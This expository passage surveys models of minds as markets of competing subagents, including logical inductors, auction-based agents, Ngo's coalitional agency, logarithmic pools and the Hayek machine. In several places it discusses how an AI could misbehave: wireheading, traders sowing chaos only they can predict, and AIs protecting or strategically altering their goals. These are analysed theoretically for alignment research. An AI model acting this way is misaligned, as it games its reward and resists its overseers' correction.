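These numbers limit how much any trader can win. With the weights included, all the copies together can never lose more than $2, and the crowd gains less than $1. No copy's weighted gain can therefore exceed $3, so its unweighted gain is at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The limit is $12 for the first trader's $1 copy and about $6.3 million for the twentieth trader's. If the twentieth trader makes 50 cents a day from a mistake in the prices, the proof guarantees a correction only after about 12.6 million days. If it can reinvest its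 winnings and double its money every day, it reaches the limit in 23 days. But it can reinvest only if its claims are settled quickly, because the budget counts every open bet as a possible loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is too slow for practical use. They also prove that no computable formula gives the time a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a provable sentence. With such a formula, a program could identify every unprovable sentence by its failure to reach a high price on time, but no program can identify them all.

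### Trading on one subject only

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a fixed list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the reasoner might observe. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, no evidence can add it. A logical inductor, by contrast, eventually includes every efficiently computable trading strategy. A trader may also stay out of any market where it has nothing to add, which changes how small parties fare.

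Suppose a specialist has $1 and the other traders together have $9. The specialist is good at telling whether a long sum of ones, 1 + 1 + … + 1, is even. It assigns 90 percent probability to true claims that such a sum is even, while the others assign 50 percent. On another subject, the others assign 90 percent to true claims, and the specialist's best guess is 50 percent. For simplicity, everyone who bets follows the Kelly rule, although logical induction doesn't require this. The table compares a specialist that can decline to bet on the other subject with one that must bet on everything.

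| Round | Subject | Money if it can stay out | Money if it must bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sums | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| 2 | Other | $1.67 | $1.00 |
| 3 | Sums | $2.65 | $1.67 |
| 4 | Other | $2.65 | $1.00 |
| 5 | Sums | $3.93 | $1.67 |
| 6 | Other | $3.93 | $1.00 |

The right-hand column also shows what happens to a hypothesis under Bayes' rule and to a principal's bargaining weight under Critch's rule. Both rules count every observation, so a party's ignorance of one subject can cancel out its skill in another. A trader that stays out of a market gets the same result as if it had adopted the market's price as its belief. A hypothesis on a Bayesian's list can't do this, because its predictions don't depend on those of the other hypotheses.

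Traders can also profit from flaws in the prices without having an opinion on the question itself. If a sentence costs 60 cents and its negation costs 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1. When one rich trader dominates the prices, the others can profit from its inconsistencies. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a major difference from methods that average experts' forecasts. Each trader may contribute a single small correction, and the market combines these corrections into a view that no one trader holds.

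### The Bayesian Tyrant

In Abram Demski's parable *The Bayesian Tyrant*, a king sets up a betting market to forecast taxes and harvests. A man known as the Fool makes steady profits without knowing anything about either. He first exploits price differences between the king's hall and a tavern, until the king bans all other gambling. He then keeps records and finds that events the market prices at 90 percent happen about 85 percent of the time, so he can bet against them and win on average.

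The king is disgusted that anyone can make money without bringing in outside information. He decrees that every bet must be a Kelly bet based on probabilities registered in advance and updated only by Bayes' rule. Most traders find this too much work and leave. The Fool stays and registers a forecast that depends on numbers posted on a tree. A secret group of the excluded gamblers works out the numbers, which are good enough to drive some of the other Bayesians out of business. When the king tries to arrest the Fool, the gamblers depose him. A neighboring king later explains that he could have enforced Kelly betting safely if he had let traders choose their probabilities however they liked.

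This advice describes a halfway point between Bayesian updating and logical induction. Wealth still moves between traders as Bayes' rule would move probability between hypotheses, but each trader may revise its own beliefs in any way. Demski sees no reason to expect traders that follow Bayes' rule to outcompete the others. Traders that don't follow it can also improve their forecasts by thinking longer about old evidence.

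This contrast is weaker than it looks for ordinary observations. Blume and Easley showed that any method of forecasting from past observations matches some set of initial beliefs, so an outsider can always describe the Fool as a Bayesian with an unusual prior. The contrast matters when computing power is the main constraint, because no one could have written down that prior in advance. Demski also concedes that the trade between the hall and the tavern has no exact counterpart in logical induction, which has only one market.

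A small trader that is right about one subject does well in such a market. Being small doesn't slow its growth, and may even help. In the example with sums, the specialist's money grows by 67 percent in the first round it wins and by 49 percent in the third, because as it gets richer its own bets push the price toward its belief and leave less to gain. Once the price is right, it stops earning from that subject. It keeps what it has won, but needs some advantage in other subjects to make more money there. If the other traders learn to stay out of its subject, it can set the prices there with very little money.

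Under Critch's rule, by contrast, a principal's weight applies to every decision. A principal who predicts the weather better gains more say over the family's holidays as well as over when to carry an umbrella. How much influence a part of a mind can gain from a narrow skill therefore depends heavily on whether the parts resemble specialists or principals.

### Wealth without values

The traders in a logical inductor have wealth and strategies but no preferences over outcomes. A trader's wealth gives it influence only over what the reasoner believes, so two agents could use the same logical inductor, with the same rich and poor traders, to pursue opposite goals. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm makes no decisions, not even about which question to think about next.

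The theory shows how a component can gain influence over an agent's beliefs, but connecting that influence to values takes a further assumption. Without that assumption, the theory can't show whether a slight concern for humans would gain or lose influence inside the agent. Critch's theorem makes the connection by pairing each set of beliefs with a utility function, and some later models let traders vote on values as well as bet.

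### Bidders that must keep their promises

A market can also choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. Its hypotheses are programs that recommend an option and promise a specific reward for taking it.

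Their algorithm holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward.

Suppose one bidder always promises 0.9 but delivers 0.4, while another promises 0.6 and delivers it. Each starts with a wealth of 1. The overpromiser wins the first auction, pays 0.9, gets back 0.4 and has 0.5 left. It can no longer bid 0.6, so the honest bidder wins the next auction, pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back.

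The overpromiser isn't shut out forever, because the algorithm also pays every bidder an allowance. The allowance shrinks each round, but its total grows without limit. If it is 1/n in round n, it adds up to about 14.4 over a million rounds. Each auction the overpromiser wins costs it more than 0.2, since it must outbid the honest bidder and then receives only 0.4, so it can win fewer than 80 of the million auctions. These occasional wins let the agent notice if the bidder's advice has improved.

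The auction is one way to meet a more general criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the total shortfall of rewards against promises grows without limit.

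Together, the conditions guarantee good results on average. Suppose that in every round some option is sure to yield at least a certain reward, and that an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount. A hypothesis could then recommend that option and promise that amount. It would never fall short, so the agent could reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates would be at least as high as the promises, and since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward would be at least as high as the average promise. The agent also does at least as well as the average payoff of an option whose payoffs are random, or merely unpredictable to the agent. For example, an agent that chooses each round between a fixed payment and a distant binary digit of π learns to take the payment when it is more than 1/2 and the digit when it is less.

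The guarantee also covers a problem that an agent with perfect logical knowledge cannot solve. The first option gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent gets 0 whenever it tries the second option, so it learns to take the 1/2 almost every time.

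*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the main results on logical inductors and on these agents as precise forms of the efficient market hypothesis, roughly the claim that market prices leave no easy profits. It places the auction in a line of earlier market-based learning programs.

Like a trader, a bidder can specialize, by promising 0 in every round outside its subject. But unlike a trader, it gains no further influence from wealth above 1, because no promise exceeds 1. A late entrant with a wealth of 1 can therefore outbid a bidder that has accumulated thousands. A bidder that promises too little, such as 0.5 for advice that would earn 0.8, loses every time to the honest bidder in the example, and the criterion doesn't require the agent to test the low bidder.

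The agent has to do slightly more computing than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would repeatedly reject that hypothesis without ever testing it, which violates the coverage condition.

Oesterheld and colleagues also study two such agents playing a game against each other. They prove that the agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by always making the same choice. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each agent aims only at the current round's reward. The theorem shows that some pairs of these agents cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that every pair will.

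These bidders recommend actions as well as make forecasts, so they influence what the agent does. But they have no values of their own, because they are all scored on the same external reward. Suppose a bidder's advice always served some further aim and lowered the reward by 0.1 as a result. If the bidder promised only the reward it could deliver, it would lose to any rival whose advice was the same except that it didn't serve that aim. If it promised more, it would lose wealth each time it won. It could keep regular control only where its aim didn't lower the reward, or where no rival could earn as much reward.

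## Minds modelled as societies of competing parts

In some models, the parts of a mind compete over what the mind values as well as over what it believes and does, unlike in the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues devised. Depending on the model, a part gains influence by predicting accurately or by getting reward, or its influence is fixed at the start.

### From Minsky's agencies to bids for action

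Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, presented the best-known model of this kind in the 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In its *Prologue*, Minsky proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, called agents, each able to do only a simple thing that needs no thought. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, the theory grew out of discussions between Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s.

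Minsky's agents don't compete by predicting well. *Glossary of Terms*, a list of definitions from Minsky's book, includes a "principle of non-compromise", under which the longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the weaker the agent becomes against its rivals, until others take over. So an agent with accurate beliefs could lose to a mistaken rival if its own subordinates are in conflict and the rival's are not.

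Minsky once grew sleepy over a problem and stayed awake by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. He explains that the agency for work used anger to hold off sleep because it could not switch sleep off directly. If it could, it would soon wear out the body. Minsky infers that a mind needs checks that stop any agency from seizing and keeping control over the rest. Critch's theorem provides no such check, since one party can end up with nearly all the bargaining weight.

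Kaj Sotala (2019) quotes this story in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* and gives prediction a role. Sotala starts from a neuroscientific model of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps select actions. Brain systems send it bids for or against an action, and a strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action wins. While a diner eats in peace, the hunger system outbids the threat system. If two velociraptors charge in through the window, the threat system's bid jumps and the diner runs.

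The weight of a bid depends partly on accuracy. Sotala cites a model by Daw and colleagues in which the brain compares a slow, goal-directed control system with a fast, habitual one, and the system with the more accurate predictions directs behavior. Sotala suggests that the brain may do this for many subsystems, giving extra weight to whichever has done best in the situation at hand. This influence is local, unlike a principal's bargaining weight, so a subsystem that predicts well during driving gains influence only over driving.

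A part's influence also depends on how important its concern seems, which can outweigh the accuracy of its forecasts. Sotala describes Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. As an adult, Eric still agrees to whatever people ask because a "protector" subsystem bids against refusing. The protector's forecast is out of date, but the mind gives its bids great weight because the outcome it guards against once seemed catastrophic. As long as Eric never refuses anyone, he gets no evidence that refusing has become safe. A part can therefore keep its influence despite a false belief if its advice prevents the belief from being tested.

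### Ngo's market in beliefs, actions and values

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the model that treats a network as a composite of subagents, has also sketched a mind made of traders. Ngo calls it a messy toy model and credits most of its ideas to others, especially Garrabrant and Demski. It combines three institutions:

- **A prediction market**, where traders bet on what the agent will observe.
- **An auction for actions**, where traders bid to control what the agent does for some number of steps.
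- **An election on values**, where traders spend money on votes about which actions earn reward and which states of the world count as good.

A trader can take part in any of the three or stay out. It earns money by predicting observations accurately, or by taking actions that lead to reward or raise the agent's expected future value. It spends money on control, votes and computation. New traders keep appearing, as in a logical inductor.

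Traders buy votes with money they earn from prediction and action, so the traders that succeed at those two things come to dominate the agent's values. Suppose two traders start with 10 units each and spend a tenth of their money on votes every round. One is a forecaster that earns 2 units a round from its predictions. The other has values but no skill, so it earns nothing.

| Rounds completed | Forecaster's money | Other trader's money | Forecaster's share of the votes |
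|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 83% |
| 20 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 94% |

The unskilled trader never loses a bet, but it loses influence because voting uses up its money. A value in Ngo's model therefore needs an income to keep its influence. In Critch's theorem, by contrast, the agent can act on a party's values any number of times without reducing that party's weight, which falls only when the party predicts poorly.

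Ngo also expects the rich traders to favor values stated in concepts they already use for prediction or action, because using other concepts would require more computation. For example, a trader that forecasts people's behavior from their moods could vote for good moods with little extra computation. If privacy plays no part in its forecasts, it would need more computation to represent privacy.

The cost of computation also gives traders a reason to merge. If two traders each pay 1 unit a round for the same weather calculation, merging saves them 1 unit a round. Ngo considers merging hard to analyze in general because it depends on the traders' internal details. Ngo doesn't specify in the sketch whose values the merged trader votes for, so a small trader might preserve its values by joining a rich one, or it might lose them.

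Influence shifts among the traders because they buy votes with the same money they earn by predicting and acting. This is a design choice, not a theorem, whereas the shift among Critch's principals follows from Pareto optimality. If the mind gave every trader equal votes regardless of wealth, earning more money would no longer bring more influence.

### Traders that shape what they predict

If a trader can act as well as bet, it can make its own predictions come true. Suppose it holds a tenth of the money and wins control of a robot's arm, which can move left or right. The other traders consider the two equally likely and split all their money evenly between them. The controlling trader stakes everything on the movement it has chosen, so each movement doubles the ratio of its money to theirs. After seven movements, the ratio has risen from 1:9 to 128:9 and the trader holds 93 percent of the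 money, less whatever it paid for control, but the agent has learned nothing useful. One critic of Ngo's model concluded that a trader that cares only about accurate predictions does best by creating as much chaos as possible of a kind that only it can foresee.

Critch's rule blocks the simplest version of this trick, because the agent's own actions don't change the weights. A market could copy this feature by paying only for predictions of what follows an action. But a trader could still scatter objects around a room in a pattern that only it understands and then bet on where they are. Critch's principals can't do this, because they adopt one policy together at the start and none of them takes over the agent to win a bet.

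A rich trader could also use its votes to reward something easy and then collect the reward forever. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Ngo replies that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid for the chance to earn it. If a task pays 10 and several traders can do it, bidding raises the price of control to nearly 10, leaving almost no profit. To profit, the rich trader would need a task that only it could do well. If its best rival could earn only 3 from the task, the rich trader could win control for slightly more than 3 and keep almost 7.

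The critic who raised the problem objected that a trader that already has most of the money doesn't need a large profit. It can keep voting for the easy task and paying for control, and no other trader is rich enough to stop it. Ngo grants that a trader with a large share of the wealth might also keep the agent somewhere dull, such as a dark room, so that rivals have nothing to predict. Ngo compares this to depression, and the wider problem to people who join a cult and then look for evidence that the cult is right. Since real minds fail in these ways, Ngo thinks a model should make such failures unlikely rather than rule them out.

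One remedy is to give votes diminishing returns. Under quadratic voting, which Ngo mentions as a possibility, n votes cost n² units, so a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes. If one trader has 91 units and nine others have 1 unit each, the rich trader's share of the votes falls from 91 percent to about 51 percent. But it could get back to 91 percent by splitting into 91 traders with 1 unit each. The rule also penalizes mergers, since two traders with 1 unit each have two votes between them but would have only about 1.4 if they merged. Even where diminishing returns work as intended, they slow down good new ideas as well as bad ones, which the critic was willing to accept.

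Another remedy is to subsidize some traders. The critic proposed giving money to traders at random, which resembles the allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues pay their bidders. Ngo would use subsidies to represent rewards built into a brain, such as the human response to social status. If the unskilled trader in the table received half a unit every round, its share of the votes would settle at 20 percent instead of falling toward zero. The size of the subsidy, rather than skill, would then determine how much that trader's values counted.

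For a trained AI, the natural source of such subsidies is the training reward. The same critic distinguished this reward, which shapes the agent only during training, from the bargaining among its parts, which can continue afterward. In the numerical example, a trader whose share has settled at 20 percent of the votes falls to 3 percent twenty rounds after losing its subsidy.

### Coalitional agency

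Ngo developed these ideas in 2025 into a proposal called coalitional agency. An earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, had introduced the idea in response to Ngo's own argument that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until they want only to produce as much as possible of something simple and worthless. Ngo thought the AIs themselves might prevent this, since agents often have reason to protect their existing goals.

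In the 2025 proposal, Ngo objects that Harsanyi's weighted sum can give one party everything, as it did with the 100 acres. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for a cake instead, but the loser would then have a reason to break the deal. Both also have a reason to lie about how much they value the cake. Ngo therefore wants parties to agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each party does best by following honestly. "I cut, you choose" is a familiar example. A mind might instead give each subagent sole charge of one type of decision, or let one subagent choose which other to delegate to.

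Ngo also approaches the problem from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and a goal is a prediction so rigid that the agent acts to make it true. When predictions conflict, the standard method averages them, weighted by confidence. A subagent could exploit this by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo would replace the average with the three institutions of the earlier model. Predictions would go through a market, because a trader can profit from foreseeing any single part of a complex plan. Actions would be auctioned, because a subagent must control every part of the plan at once to carry it out. Values would be put to a vote, because no observed outcome could settle a bet on them.

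For the vote, Ngo favors a method that Newberry and Ord proposed for moral decisions. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which encourages compromise. Suppose two equal voters each value their own favorite at 10 and the other's at 0. Voting for their favorites gives each an expected value of 5, so both gain if they both switch to a compromise that each values at 7. But voters who expect to bargain may start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

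Ngo hypothesises that parties bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and vote. Ngo cites Critch's theorem in support, because its parties in effect bet their influence on their disagreements. The theorem supports the hypothesis only partly, since it covers only parties that agree on a complete policy and report their beliefs honestly. The proposal also leaves open whether winnings in the prediction market buy votes on values, as they do in Ngo's earlier model. If they don't, a subagent that predicts well gains influence over the agent's beliefs and perhaps its actions, but not over what it values.

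The sharpest criticism is that two merging agents would surely want a Pareto-optimal result, which means maximizing some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answers with the example of a marriage. A couple could reach such a result if one spouse made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power. Most couples divide the decisions and accept that some will clash.

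Critics replied that two AIs might solve the problem of trust by jointly supervising the building of a successor, so that each could check its code. Ngo thinks this works only if the successor's goals are written explicitly in its code, which isn't the case for a neural network. An AI might also change its goals before the merger to improve its bargaining position, for example by making itself truly furious if it gets no cake.

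This dispute is about parties that can deceive or desert each other. Ngo wants one theory that applies to countries, people and the parts of a person, but another critic doubted that a single theory could cover them all. Evolution selects whole animals, so the organs of one body live or die together, which strongly favours cooperation, whereas members of a community have partly separate fates. Developers usually train a neural network as a unit too, so its parts may have little need for safeguards against each other.

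The theory also has not been worked out mathematically, as Ngo acknowledges. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that the field has no good formalism for agents made of agents, and requires the whole to be the same kind of object as its parts. A vote among agents that produces only a contract does not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Ngo responds by treating the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of the coalition's votes as its goals.

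### A pool with fixed exponents

The model by Lee and colleagues does have its mathematics, and the whole is the same kind of object as the parts, since both are probability distributions. Its formula for two subagents is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z,

where o is an outcome, the exponents β₁ and β₂ are weights that add up to one, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a logarithmic pool. A linear pool would instead average the probabilities, as Bayes' rule does with the farmer's two weather models.

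With weights of 0.25 for the 80 percent model and 0.75 for the 40 percent model, the logarithmic pool puts the chance of rain at 51 percent, close to the linear pool's 50 percent. One rainy day raises the linear pool's forecast to 56 percent, but the logarithmic pool's forecast would stay at 51 percent even after a hundred rainy days.

The reason is visible if one pools the subagents' probabilities for whole histories. Let h be what has happened so far and o the next outcome. The linear pool gives the two together a probability of

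w₁ × P₁(h) × P₁(o | h) + w₂ × P₂(h) × P₂(o | h).

Each subagent's likelihood, P₁(h) or P₂(h), multiplies only its own term of the sum, so the better predictor's term grows relative to the other. The logarithmic pool multiplies everything together instead:

P₁(h)^β₁ × P₂(h)^β₂ × P₁(o | h)^β₁ × P₂(o | h)^β₂ / Z.

The factors containing the likelihoods are now the same for every possible next outcome, so they cancel out of the next outcome's probability. Each subagent may learn from h, but its exponent does not change.

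This matters for real networks because many of them add up scores from different components and then convert the total into probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that any such sum is exactly a logarithmic pool. A network could still shift influence toward the better predictor if its earlier layers strengthened or weakened each component's score according to how well that component had predicted so far. The exponents would then depend on the history, which the fixed-exponent formula doesn't describe.

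Training can change the exponents from outside, but it doesn't follow Bayes' rule either. If training raises the pool's log-probability of what happened, a rainy day raises the exponent of the model that forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain and lowers the other model's. A dry day does the reverse. If the true chance of rain is 51 percent, these changes cancel out on average. The 80 percent model then keeps its weight of 0.25 because its error offsets the other model's, even though it predicts much worse. Under Bayes' rule, the odds against it would grow about 250-fold in a typical month.

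Lee and colleagues change the weights to study the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be, say, helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite behavior. They suppose that someone strengthens a benevolent persona, "Luigi", while the model's overall output stays close to what it was. They prove that if the other benevolent components don't lose weight, an opposed persona, "Waluigi", must gain some to offset the change. They also prove that, for the same small amount of change to the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad behavior more than strengthening Luigi alone. Neither result depends on how well a persona has predicted.

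It's also unclear what a weight in this model measures. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents, with weights chosen in advance. For example, a 50 percent forecast of rain could come from two equally weighted subagents that give rain 80 and 20 percent, or from the same 80 percent subagent with a weight of 0.25 and another that gives rain 39 percent. So we can't tell from a network's output at one moment how much weight a caring subagent has, or whether the network contains one. Lee and colleagues accept that their components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

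### Whether shards have beliefs of their own

Shards are a less abstract candidate for the parts of a trained network, but the original account of shard theory describes them as "not full subagents" and compares most of them to a bacterium or a thermostat. In *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo (ricraz) objects that this leaves out the most interesting question, which is how simple habits combine into agents that pursue goals. Another critic in the same discussion complains that the theory moves from crude rules, such as "if a diamond is near, go to it", to shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little explanation of what happens in between. One of the theory's developers agrees that the gap is substantial.

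The discussion under ricraz's post also quotes the theory's main example, a baby that learns to get juice. At first the baby only grabs juice it sees. Meanwhile its brain learns a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next. Once that model can represent juice behind the baby, reward strengthens the habit of turning around to reach it. Later the brain learns to plan, and the juice shard "bids" for plans that, according to the world model, lead to juice.

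On this account, the shards share one world model and one planner. A juice shard and a friendship shard favour different plans, but they use the same forecast of what each plan will bring. Because they don't disagree about the facts, Critch's rule doesn't shift weight from one to the other. Shards are instead strengthened by reward. If bringing a memory of juice to mind has led to juice in the past, the juice shard becomes more likely to do it again. A trader in Ngo's model might search for better ways to influence the planner, but a shard doesn't do this by default.

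In a comment under *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala suggests that people's values rest on "disparate models held by different subagents with different priorities". If so, the subagents could disagree about facts, and evidence could favor one over another. But Sotala also thinks that many of the subagents' predictions draw on shared tools, such as an intuitive sense of physics. Two subagents might then agree about where a falling cup will land but disagree about whether a stranger is dangerous. Evidence could shift weight between them only where their predictions differ, as they do about the stranger.

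Some proponents of shard theory have also moved away from the idea of a single world model. They suggest that a mind has many overlapping ways of describing the world and uses whichever suits the occasion. They also note that calling a network's three layers three agents changes nothing about how it learns. The label becomes useful only if training makes the layers specialize, for instance if rewards for helping people change one layer and rewards for solving math problems change another. Such layers could come to have different values. They could also come to have different beliefs, but only if each made its own forecasts instead of taking them from the others.

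Even a shard that does no forecasting has something like a belief, because its strength reflects how often acting on it has led to reward. A habit of checking the phone when bored amounts to an estimate that doing so will be rewarding. This estimate resembles a bidder's promise in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues more than a principal's view of the world. Experience tests it only when the agent acts on the shard, and the shard loses influence for an error only if the resulting reward is disappointing. A shard that cares about people could therefore be quite wrong about the weather, or about the color of a cake, without losing influence.

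## Experiments with agents whose parts compete for control

The most direct test of Critch's rule is a small simulation in which the rule determines which of two goals an agent heads for. A longer series of experiments uses agents made of parts that buy and sell control. Several recent studies track the values of language models during training.

### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time. Two principals each want the agent to reach a different goal square. Principal 1 believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighboring square it did not aim for. The agent always knows where it is but not which principal is right about the ice. Its weight on principal 1's goal is the probability it gives to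 principal 1's view, as with the imaginary coin in Critch's proof.

The researchers computed the policy in advance using point-based value iteration. This method plans for a sample of the agent's possible beliefs, 331 in this case, and extends the plan to the beliefs in between.

The agent first followed the policy in a world where moves never fail. It set off toward goal 2, in the top right corner, but at frame 9, after eight successful moves, it turned down toward goal 1. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Eight successes multiplied it by 1.25⁸, or about 6. If principal 1's weight had started at 0.3, for example, it would have reached 0.72.

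Eight good moves in a row are fairly weak evidence, because an agent makes them about 17 percent of the time even on slippery ice. If principal 2 is right, the same policy would therefore still turn away from goal 2 in roughly one run in six, and only a slip on the way to goal 1 would turn it back.

The researchers then ran the policy on slippery ice, where the first move failed. Principal 1 had given failure a probability of zero, so its weight fell permanently to zero and the agent went to goal 2. If principal 1 had expected 1 percent of moves to fail, the slip would have divided the ratio of the weights by 20, and about 14 successful moves in a row would have restored it.

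Desai and colleagues also examined when a losing principal might be tempted to abandon the agreement. At each point along the two routes, they estimated the losing principal's expected reward by averaging 100 simulations of the rest of the journey in the world it believed in. In the world without slips, principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9 and then dropped sharply. Its weight had been shrinking since the first move, but this had little effect on its expected reward until the agent changed direction. On slippery ice, principal 1's expected reward dropped sharply as soon as its weight reached zero.

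Reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues asked for more experiments and noted that the grid has few states. One objected that the agent does not really do reinforcement learning, because it plans with models it has from the start instead of learning from rewards. The simulation shows that an approximate planner can carry out the theorem's policy. But the researchers wrote in both principals' beliefs and goals by hand and tied each belief to a goal, so the test cannot show whether the parts of a trained network have such pairs of beliefs and goals.

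### The Hayek machine

Systems built as internal economies leave more to learning. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes Eric Baum's Hayek machine, which consists entirely of traders, each a short computer program with its own wealth. The machine holds an auction before every step, and wealth limits each bid, as in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues. Each trader bids its estimate of how valuable the result of its next actions would be. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and acts. It then collects any reward from the world plus the winning bid in the next auction.

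Suppose that solving a problem earns 10. One trader pays 3 for control and clears away some blocks. A second pays the first 5 for control and stacks other blocks. A third pays the second 8, finishes the job and collects the 10. They make profits of 2, 3 and 2, although only the third received the reward for solving the problem. If the first trader had left the blocks in a mess and the next bid had been only 1, it would have lost 2.

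A trader with more than ten times the starting capital funds a new, randomly altered copy of itself and takes a share of the copy's profits. The machine removes any trader whose wealth falls below its starting capital. Traders also pay a small tax on the computing they use.

The main task was a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. The Hayek machine had to copy the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time among the other three, and it earned nothing until the copy was complete. Starting from random programs, the best run learned to solve almost 90 percent of puzzles with 200 blocks in the target stack. The programs could use a hand-written function that counts the correct blocks. A neural network that Baum and Durdanovic trained with the same function, on an easier version of the puzzle, solved puzzles of no more than eight blocks. Without the function, the Hayek machine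 solved puzzles of about 50 blocks.

Control remained divided among a thousand or more traders. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding right ones, and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. Stackers won auctions only in positions where their particular moves helped, so no single trader could run the whole process. Rich traders also had to fund new ones, which kept adding competitors.

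Baum and Durdanovic found that this depended on strict bookkeeping. When they let traders create money, the traders learned to do that instead of solving puzzles. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed into nearly random programs. In another variant, a higher bid only raised a trader's chance of winning, so the highest bidder could lose. That version never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks. They blame a similar fault for the failure of John Holland's earlier classifier systems, in which many rules shared each reward. A rule could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if it had made the result worse.

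The Hayek machine moves control toward accurate forecasters, as the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues does, but its traders all work for the same reward and have no values of their own.

### Auctions that encourage honest bids

A trader in the Hayek machine pays what it bids, so it has an incentive to bid less than its estimate of what control is worth. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) changes the rule so that the winner pays only the second-highest bid and receives the reward plus the highest bid in the next auction. In a single such auction, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the prize is worth to it. The paper proves that, over a series of auctions, if every trader bids the total reward that would follow from its action, none gains by changing its bids, and the group acts optimally.

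Other stable outcomes are worse, because the trader who values control less can keep it. Suppose that control is worth 1 to one trader and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is 0. To win, the second would have to bid more than 100 and then pay 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The rule can also create money, because the previous winner receives the highest bid while the new winner pays only the second-highest. This leads to market bubbles.

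Chang and colleagues solved both problems by giving every trader a clone that can take the same action. A trader and its clone value control equally, so the two highest bids are the same when all traders bid honestly, and any trader that bids too little loses to its clone.

In one test, traders moved the agent left or right along a chain of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 only at the right end. Without clones, the traders failed to learn the best policy. The most successful version used clones and gave the previous winner exactly what the next winner paid. Its traders learned to pass the final reward back along the chain, so that each earned something for moving the agent closer to the goal. In a version where the previous winner received more than the next winner paid, a bubble formed and the trader that moved the agent left outbid the one that moved it right.

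In a harder task, the group had to undo the rotation and shift of a handwritten digit so that a fixed classifier could recognize it. The group earned an average of 0.933 out of 1. In a third environment, traders controlled ready-made skills for opening a door and for reaching a green or a blue goal. When the researchers moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the group adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

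These traders have no savings that limit their bids, so wealth cannot accumulate or concentrate. A small neural network sets each trader's bids, and training adjusts the network to raise that trader's profit. The traders also showed little resemblance to parties with values when the goal changed. The trader that could reach the green goal lost control because the reward had moved, and nothing in its design would have made it defend that goal.

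### Markets of goods and of language models

In all these systems, one trader at a time controls the entire world. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a "deep" market and propose a "wide" one, which divides the world into goods. Traders would buy bundles of goods at prices that balance supply and demand, transform only what they own, and sell the results. A trader that makes steel from iron ore would need to value only those two goods. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiment with this design, so how wealth would spread in such a market is unknown. They expect practical difficulties because trying out large numbers of traders is much less efficient than the gradient methods that train neural networks.

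The paper also proves that a market can reproduce the calculations of a simple neural network. The proof treats each layer as the action of a trader and gives wealth only to the traders whose actions match the network's layers. The proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary training moves wealth between parts of a network, and the paper stresses that its market learns by a different method.

One suggestion is to replace the market's fixed reward with "consumers" who bid for the states of the world they want. How much each consumer's values counted would then depend on its budget. A trader's skill would affect this only if its profits went to some of the consumers.

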